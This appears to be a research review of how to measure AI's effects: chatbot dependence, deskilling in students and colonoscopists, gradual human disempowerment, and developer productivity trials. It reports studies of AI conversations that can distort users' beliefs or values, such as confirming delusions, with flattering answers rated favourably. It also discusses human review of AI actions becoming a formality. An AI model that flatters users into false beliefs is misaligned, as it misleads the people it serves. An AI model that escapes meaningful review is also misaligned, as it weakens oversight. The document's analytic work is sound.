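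The adjustment for time makes even these small effects harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. If longer conversations increase dependence, adjusting for time removes the part of the voice's effect that comes from longer use and makes the voice look more benign than it is.

Every participant used ChatGPT, so comparing the nine conditions cannot reveal an effect that ChatGPT had equally in all of them. The Danish comparison of workplaces has the same limitation. Loneliness fell slightly over the month and people socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

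Participants in the trial also used ChatGPT very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour a day would exceed that total on the third day. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so any dependence that formed in that week counts as part of the starting level. The trial could also miss rare harm. If one user in 100 became seriously dependent, a condition with 109 people would have a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

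### Heavy users

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end of the month, used it more compulsively and socialized less with other people. All four links were highly significant, but they are weaker evidence of cause than the comparisons between conditions, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends during the month may talk to ChatGPT more and still be lonelier at the end, even if the conversations helped. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for a later break-up.

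The randomized comparisons therefore give fairly strong evidence about which version of ChatGPT is better for light users, but most people want to know whether heavy use is harmful, and the correlations are only weak evidence about that. A trial could test it by randomly assigning people to different amounts of chatbot use, including none.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, some participants talked to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for three weeks while a comparison group played games. Earlier research suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, which would leave only two weeks for it to affect someone's friendships.

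Responses can also change direction with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it seek an emotional bond more or less strongly. People found the relationship-seeking versions more appealing at first, but this appeal faded over time. Meanwhile, they warmed to the versions that avoided a relationship. A single-session study would have shown only the initial appeal. The later decline doesn't rule out dependence, because people can still need something they no longer much enjoy.

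### Practice with AI, exams without it

Researchers can test for dependence directly by taking the AI away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They assigned about fifty classes to three groups for four mathematics sessions. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Another used a tutor version, which had the correct solutions in its instructions and was told to give hints without revealing the answer. The third had only textbooks and notes. At the end of each session, every student took an exam without any help, on problems very similar to those they had practised.

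Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The size of the ordinary chatbot's harm is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a 3% loss to a 30% loss. The tutor's interval runs from a 9% loss to a 7% gain, so its null result does not rule out some harm.

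Distraction from laptops probably doesn't explain the drop in exam scores. The textbook group had no laptops, but the tutor group did, and its scores hardly fell.

Another possibility is that the chatbot misled students, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think students mostly copied its answers without learning the method. As evidence, they report that the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem had no significant effect on scores for the matching exam problem. That null result is too imprecise to rule out that the chatbot misled students, because at the unfavourable end of its 95% interval, logical errors would account for most of the harm.

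The students misjudged how AI had affected their performance. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had significantly improved their exam results. A survey that asked people whether AI had weakened their skills could therefore produce a null result even when a test would show a loss.

AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the tutor group.

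### Fifteen minutes of fractions

A more recent set of experiments makes copying a more likely explanation than wrong answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem. In their first experiment, 354 paid volunteers attempted 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

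That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, which left stronger participants in the comparison group. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, Liu and colleagues used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%, still a significant difference.

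The difference in skipping, 10% versus 7%, was no longer statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spread of scores, is about −2 to +6 percentage points, so AI could have had no effect on persistence or nearly doubled the skipping rate.

The second experiment also shows how strongly users select themselves. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The comparison group, which had no AI, solved 77%. Having access to an AI without using it is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so the non-users were probably better already, and the 24-point gap between them and those who asked for answers is probably not all a loss caused by the AI. A pretest had found no significant difference between these two groups, but it consisted of only three easy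 problems.

People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the experiment measured missed practice and perhaps reluctance to work without help, among participants whose pay didn't depend on their answers. The Turkish exam, taken in the same session as the practice, likewise shows that students learned less, but not that they lost a skill they already had. Liu and colleagues cite one study, by Barcaui, that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

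### Doctors before and after AI

To detect the loss of a skill, researchers need to study people who already had it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

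The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a decline of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The rate was 25.3% on the days with AI. A study that began after AI arrived would have compared this with 22.4% and reported a benefit of 2.9 points, but the estimate would have been too imprecise to be statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of these systems may have exaggerated their benefits in this way, because the doctors who work without AI in such trials also use it on other patients.

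The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and at least 1,382 in the second. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records don't show, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, but the study has no data on examination length.

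Five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Some of the decline could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months, a possibility the researchers raise for the centres with the highest starting rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but the interval around that null result includes a rise or fall of nearly half.

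### Attempts to replicate the Polish result

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Their rates before and after AI did not differ significantly once adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

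For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%, a loss of five percentage points. The Norwegian and Polish estimates also don't differ significantly. As odds ratios, they differ by 1.8 times the standard error of the difference. Both studies are consistent with a modest loss of skill.

The less experienced doctors could have lost some skill without showing it. About 17 months separated their examinations before and after AI, and trainees usually improve over such a period. If experience had raised their detection rate by four points and reliance on AI had lowered it by four, the rate would not have changed. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

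The timing of the tests may explain some of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covered three years at one centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill at that centre, but the study had no group of doctors who had never used AI, so general improvement could have offset a smaller loss.

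A Polish study even found a benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each doctor later performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, and the detection rates were 35.5% for the AI-trained group and 30.3% for the other. The paper reports a narrow interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, because it treats the 6,000 patients as independent, even though only six doctors examined them. If doctors' true rates vary with a standard deviation of just 5 points, a comparison of three with three has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

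In several of these studies, people did better with AI than without it, and that comparison alone would have suggested a simple benefit:

| Study | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher than with textbooks | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Practice scores 127% higher than with textbooks | No clear difference |
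| Budzyń and colleagues | Detection of 25.3%, against 22.4% without AI in the same months | Down from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Detection up from 31.9% to 39.5% | No clear change |

### A better test

A better study would test people without AI before they start using it, randomly give some of them access, and test both groups again without AI several times over at least a year. Suppose it produced these average scores out of 100:

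| | Without AI, at the start | Without AI, a year later | With AI, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group given AI | 70 | 68 | 85 |
| Comparison group | 70 | 74 | – |

In tests without AI, the users lost 2 points while the comparison group gained 4 from a year's experience, so AI left the users' independent skill 6 points lower than it would have been. Someone who looked only at scores with AI would miss this loss and report a gain of 15 points.

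*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic tests of this kind for doctors, using cases comparable to those they handled with AI. It warns against simply checking whether the doctors who get the most help later do worst, because difficult cases attract more help. Records of chatbot conversations are also limited, since they can show someone handing over a decision but not how well that person would decide alone.

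One test without AI isn't enough to show that a skill is lost, because people suddenly without a familiar tool may do badly for an hour out of annoyance or lack of practice. If their scores recover after two weeks without AI, the loss is easy to reverse, but if the scores stay low, the skill has probably gone. Repeated tests also show whether the loss is growing. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant link between study length and GenAI's effect on learning, but comparing different studies can't replace testing the same people over time.

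The required sample size depends on the measure. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and people's scores a year apart have a correlation of 0.7, a study with 200 people in each group has a minimum detectable effect of about 3.3 points. The Polish study had 1,443 colonoscopies. Detecting a fall of three percentage points from an adenoma detection rate of 28% would take about 28,000, or 7,000 in each of the four cells, even before allowing for differences between doctors.

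A year-long trial also has practical problems. People in the comparison group may start using AI on their own, and heavy users may drop out when asked to give it up, which would make dependence look rarer than it is. To test emotional reliance in the same way, researchers could ask people to go a week without the chatbot and measure their distress and contact with friends during that week. They would have to exclude anyone for whom suddenly losing support could be dangerous.

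### When losing a skill does no harm

Few people worry that calculators have weakened mental arithmetic. If AI does a task better and is always available, losing the ability to do it unaided may do very little harm, and people can spend the time saved on something more useful.

Suppose doctors detected adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before AI, now detect them in 36% with it, and would manage only 22% if it were switched off. The doctors have lost a real skill, but patients are still better off unless AI is unavailable for more than 57% of colonoscopies:

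break-even share = (36 − 28) / (36 − 22) = 57%

The Polish figures are less favourable. Doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the original 28.4% without it, so at face value even perfectly reliable AI would not make up for the loss. However, that gap is not statistically significant, and the purpose of finding adenomas is to prevent cancer. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found colorectal cancer in 0.11% of patients 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If AI caused that improvement, it matters more to patients than how well their doctors perform without AI. But the study compares two periods, so other improvements in care could have contributed. It also recorded advanced adenomas in under 0.2% of colonoscopies, whereas Orzeszko and colleagues found them in about 5%, so its records may be missing most advanced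 adenomas.

An average is also misleading if AI fails when people most need the skill. Bastani and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely without it. The three researchers who led the study also argue that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it affects a much wider range of skills and often makes mistakes. It has become much more reliable since 2023, but someone still needs enough skill to notice the remaining errors. Some skills are also the basis for others. Children who struggle with fractions tend to have more difficulty with later mathematics, so a student who lets AI do fractions may also find later mathematics harder.

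The calculator argument applies less well to emotional reliance. Someone who stops calling friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to may not feel any loss, but their friends may, and a questionnaire given only to users would not detect that.

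## How could a loss of human influence be measured?

People can lose influence without losing any skill. Someone may still write clear letters to the local council while the council has less and less reason to act on them. Disempowerment covers both losing the ability to form one's own judgements and losing influence over the institutions that govern one's life. The loss of influence is especially hard to measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking it, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND.

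### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that people could lose influence gradually. It argues that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They take explicit action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and they exert implicit pressure because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes needs healthy, educated workers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. The implicit pressure is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

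If AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, states are under less pressure to respond to their citizens. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and every system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

The comparison with oil-rich states suggests that institutions could weaken, though they wouldn't necessarily do so. *Democracy Report 2026*, the annual report of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), places oil-rich Saudi Arabia among the least democratic countries in the world and oil-rich Norway among the three most democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its example shows that oil wealth need not destroy good institutions, but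 it can't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its citizens' work.

### Why ordinary indicators could stay healthy

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If output tripled from 100 to 300 while labour's share fell to 25%, workers' total income would rise from 60 to 75, but they would command a quarter of the economy instead of most of it. A researcher who tracked only output and wages would miss this loss of influence.

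Public services could improve, with less crime and quicker decisions, even as people lost influence. Turnout could rise if AI made voting easier, even if politicians increasingly took their policies from AI advisers. These indicators show whether people are getting what they want, but not whether they could change the outcome if they wanted something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity "to set and reset goals", and ordinary indicators don't measure the ability to reset them. If an AI planning system builds a bus route because it predicts higher productivity, residents who happen to want the route will be satisfied. Their influence is tested only when they ask for the route to be moved.

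A null result on output, satisfaction or turnout is weak evidence either way, because we would expect healthy figures if people kept their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues would also expect them during much of its decline. A bad figure would also be hard to interpret, since a recession lowers output and satisfaction whether or not AI is involved.

Even a good measure of one democratic institution can miss a change in another. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of how much the US Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, while their measures of elections stayed stable. Someone who monitored only elections would have missed this decline, which they attribute to the concentration of power in the presidency, not to AI.

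### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in each area:

| Area | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised AI spending; the division of wealth between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people |
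| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by people; the number and depth of relationships between people and AI; changes in how culture spreads; AI models' ability to sway emotions, persuade and invent ideologies |
| State | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

They also want researchers to track how power moves between areas, for example through AI's part in lobbying.

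Most of these metrics measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they could never have built before. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish the two as an open research question. This gap is serious because, without an answer, a rise in most of these metrics has no clear meaning.

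### Three metrics and what else would move them

One possible measure is the share of decisions made mainly by AI. A retailer that lets AI set 50,000 prices a day would score high on this measure, but its directors may have more control over pricing than they did when branch managers set the prices. Counting only major decisions helps, but the result then depends on who defines "major". A law requiring a human signature on every large contract could also sharply reduce the measured share, even if the signers didn't read the contracts.

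Counting the decisions made by AI can also miss influence entirely. Suppose nine directors vote by majority, four of them always follow the same AI's advice, and the other five are equally likely to vote either way. The advice loses only if all five oppose it, so it wins 97% of the time, compared with 50% if all nine ignored it. But people cast every vote, so the number of decisions counted as made by AI is zero. Real directors don't vote at random, and they may follow the advice because it is good. Still, the example suggests why Moon and Boudreaux's approach, which models decision-making in terms of coalitions, may be more useful than counting decisions one at a time.

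Another possibility is to measure how often people overrule AI. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that in organisations with weak safeguards, machines will start a growing share of decisions and human approval will become a formality. For software operations, it suggests recording how many actions AI starts and how often people override them. The trouble is that better AI also needs less overriding:

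| | Faulty AI proposals | Faults that reviewers catch | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Later, if AI improves | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Later, if reviewers stop paying attention | 10% | 16% | 1.6% |

If reviewers override an AI's proposals less often, it could mean that supervision is working or that it has failed. An organisation could find out which by inserting known faults into the proposals and recording how many the reviewers catch.

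Unsupervised AI spending, meaning purchases that no person approves individually, can be tracked through financial records, but it can rise without people losing much influence. An AI trading program that buys the same $1 million of shares 100 times in a day makes $100 million of purchases without gaining much influence over the economy. The total would also rise with inflation, or if shoppers let an assistant reorder their groceries, even though they set the budget and can cancel the arrangement. It would also leave out purchases that a manager approves without looking at them. A better test would be to change the AI's instructions, for example by telling it to stop using a certain supplier, and measure how quickly the spending changes.

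The complexity of legislation, which is meant to indicate whether people can understand the law, is the weakest of the three metrics. Laws get more complicated when legislatures regulate new industries or add exceptions for particular groups. If a parliament passes one bill of 2,000 pages instead of 20 bills of 100 pages, the average bill becomes 20 times as long, though the amount of law is the same. AI could push the metric in either direction, since it makes long bills easier both to draft and to simplify. Complexity could even stop indicating how well people understand the law, because a citizen with a good AI assistant may understand a difficult law better than an unaided citizen understands a simple one. Researchers could instead ask a random sample of voters and legislators what a bill would do in a specific case, with and without AI help.

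All three metrics also need a starting point. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the hypothesis depends on institutions being well enough aligned with people today for corrective feedback to work. If ordinary people already have very little influence over an institution, a measure of their influence can't fall much further, and a null result would reflect the low starting point.

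### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest attempt to measure disempowerment directly is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looks at individuals. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself.

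A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. For beliefs, the AI might confirm a delusion. For values, a user might ask the AI to judge whether they are a good person. For actions, a user might send their partner AI-written messages unchanged. The researchers also recorded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment to the AI, reliance on it, treating it as an authority, and personal vulnerability.

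A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Anthropic published the approximate rates:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
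| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and one in 2,500 showed severe reliance. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software is the most common topic, so it lowers the overall average, as unaffected occupations do in studies of employment.

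Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Sampling error has little effect on this estimate, because the sample contains over 1,100 such conversations. Rating errors matter much more. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every case except the severe ones. If Claude rated 5% of conversations with moderate potential to distort beliefs as severe, those mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the severe total.

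The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that people had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, evidence that people had taken actions they regretted. They found no cases of distorted value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations, which implies a rate below about 1 in 500,000 if the classifier recognises such cases when they appear. But a case appears only if the user notices the problem and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who slowly adopts an AI's values would see no problem to mention, so the null result is weak evidence about the harm that matters most here.

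### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Conversations about high-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so a change of topics can't explain the whole increase. The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued gradually for months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause.

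The people who rate conversations, and their reasons for rating them, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 are complaints about basic mistakes and 20 have disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200, the rate rises to 3.3%, even though the number of conversations with disempowerment potential is still 20. The researchers mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase deserves further study, but it is not good evidence that AI was disempowering more people.

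Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' warning about healthy-looking indicators, at least for individuals, because a company that monitored only satisfaction could conclude that its riskiest conversations were among its best. However, few users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less flattering answer.

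The study is also limited to one company's product, and it analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show how a person changes over time. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude tells people what they want to hear more often than other sources of advice do. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend who was just as quick to agree.

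Outside researchers have since studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), a Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied but set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters. These figures are compatible because a person can delegate important work and still decide what it is for. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, so the results depend on how they word the questions, and they can't read the conversations to check the answers.

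None of this directly tests the hypothesis about institutions, because every Claude user could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while their government stopped needing them.

### An index of democratic vulnerability

A recent pilot index scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding, the erosion of democracy by those in power. It covers five possible drivers: economic inequality, a polluted information environment, divisions among elites, weak state capacity and political polarisation. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark, the least vulnerable, to 28.6 for China.

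Only 29 of the index's 117 indicators concern AI. The other 88 measure the general health of a country's democracy. The designers included them so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same AI capability. China's low score therefore partly reflects this design choice rather than evidence about AI.

A country's rank also depends on how the designers combine the drivers. New Zealand ranks 10th when they take a simple average of its five scores, but 19th when they use a geometric average, which gives more weight to low scores. Suppose one country scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on polarisation, while another scores 68 on all five. The first has the higher simple average, 70 to 68, but the lower geometric average, 66 to 68. The right choice of average depends on whether strong courts can make up for a bitterly divided public, and a formula can't settle that. International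 IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) avoids this problem by publishing 30 separate indices and no overall score.

Another weakness is that the index scores each country only on the indicators available for it, so a government could improve its score by no longer publishing an embarrassing figure. The pilot also leaves out AI use inside the executive branch, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states. The index's designers hope to add it.

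The index could be useful for deciding which countries to watch, but a falling score would not show that AI had caused harm. Democracy was declining long before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Nord and colleagues find that the average country's score peaked in 2012, and that the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025. The average weighted by population peaked in 2003. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after 2022 would wrongly attribute to AI a decline that was already under way.

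Researchers also dispute how large that decline is. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng note that most studies of the decline rely largely on experts' judgements, and they examine more objective indicators instead. *Global Challenges to Democracy* adds that India heavily influences population-weighted averages. If researchers can't agree on the existing trend, they will struggle to detect a small addition from AI.

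Counting AI failures in government is an unreliable way to measure a loss of human influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) finds that when countries put more of their public services online, they become less likely to have any AI incident on public record. Those governments may be better run, or their mistakes may be harder for outsiders to see. The paper can't distinguish between these explanations, so a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

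### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and almost nothing counteracts them. But people organise when they feel threatened. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The professionals AI threatens today may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

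The possibility that people would resist is a good objection to the idea that human influence would decline smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they spread. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) suggests that resistance might also fail because governments keep turning to visible emergencies while slower losses continue. That paper describes an imagined future around 2049, so it offers a possible mechanism but no evidence that the mechanism is at work.

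The best reply to Jedlička is that most resistance works because institutions need people. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers. If AI could do 90% of their work, the employer would lose only a tenth as much output. The Luddites and the Hollywood writers both protested when industry still needed a lot of human labour, so neither case shows what protest could achieve without that leverage. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden outbreak of unrest, so the disagreement is largely about timing and whether people will resist while they still have the power to win.

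This makes the results of protest worth measuring. If strikes over AI became more common but won fewer concessions, even where employers' profits and the law had not changed, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If strikes kept winning concessions in the industries that had automated most, that would support Jedlička's.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

The hypothesis predicts that as institutions come to need people less, they will respond less to what people want. The clearest evidence against it would be a country where AI did much of the work and generated much of the tax revenue, but shifts in public opinion still changed policy as much as before. A few such countries with strong institutions would suggest that good laws can replace the implicit pressure that comes from needing people. If policy stayed as responsive in weaker democracies too, the hypothesis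 would be much harder to defend.

Responsiveness is hard to measure precisely. Suppose researchers follow 400 policy proposals before AI spreads and 400 afterwards, half of them popular and half unpopular. In the first period, the government adopts 40% of the popular proposals and 25% of the unpopular ones, a gap of 15 points. The study could reliably detect a change in that gap only if it were about 18 points or more. It would miss even a complete loss of responsiveness more than a third of the time and a halving about four times in five, so a null result would offer little reassurance. Reliably detecting a halving would take about 2,400 proposals in each period, so researchers would have to combine data from many countries or local governments.

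The gap is also an imperfect measure, because governments may adopt popular policies for reasons unrelated to their popularity. A cleaner test would compare towns where a party barely won with towns where it barely lost, since chance largely decides such close elections. If the two groups' policies differ as much after their administrations adopt AI as before, votes still matter. If the difference shrinks towards zero, elections are losing their influence, whatever the turnout. Parties might have grown more alike for other reasons, so researchers would need to check whether the difference shrank more where administrations relied more on AI.

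Kulveit and colleagues also claim that the loss could become effectively irreversible. If a government gave an important function to AI, regretted it and took it back, that would be evidence against the claim. A single reversal would be weak evidence, though, if it happened while AI's role was still small.

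## How can effects be measured once almost everyone uses AI?

Researchers can compare governments, firms or workers that rely on AI with those that don't only while enough of the latter remain. As adoption spreads, the comparison group shrinks and its remaining members become less typical. A lawyer who still avoids AI in 2028 may be close to retirement, or may do work that AI is bad at. Other lawyers' use of AI may also have changed that lawyer's fees and clients.

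The shrinking number of non-users is the easiest of these problems to deal with. If non-users drop from 50% of a sample to 5%, a simple comparison needs about five times as many people for the same precision, and a national register can supply them. But a larger sample doesn't make the remaining 5% resemble everyone else. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable, because researchers would decide who uses AI, but it only works if the people assigned to go without AI agree to do so.

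### METR's developer trials

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has seen that agreement disappear. In the first half of 2025, it studied 16 experienced open-source software developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

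The lower end of that interval is close to zero. In a later post, METR (2025) called the slowdown less statistically robust than its other main finding, that developers are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The developers had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both results are null and imprecise. If these are 95% intervals, the trial could reliably detect only a time saving of about a third for the returning developers and about 16% for the new ones.

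In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust even these figures. More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

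Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will find no effect, no matter how many such developers it recruits.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so reluctance to give up AI was not the only cause. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

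The same problem may have affected METR's first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore not hold even for these developers' work as a whole.

The gap between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 times its standard error if the errors are independent, which is some evidence that the change between the trials reflects more than chance. But only ten of the 16 developers returned for the second trial, and they chose different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

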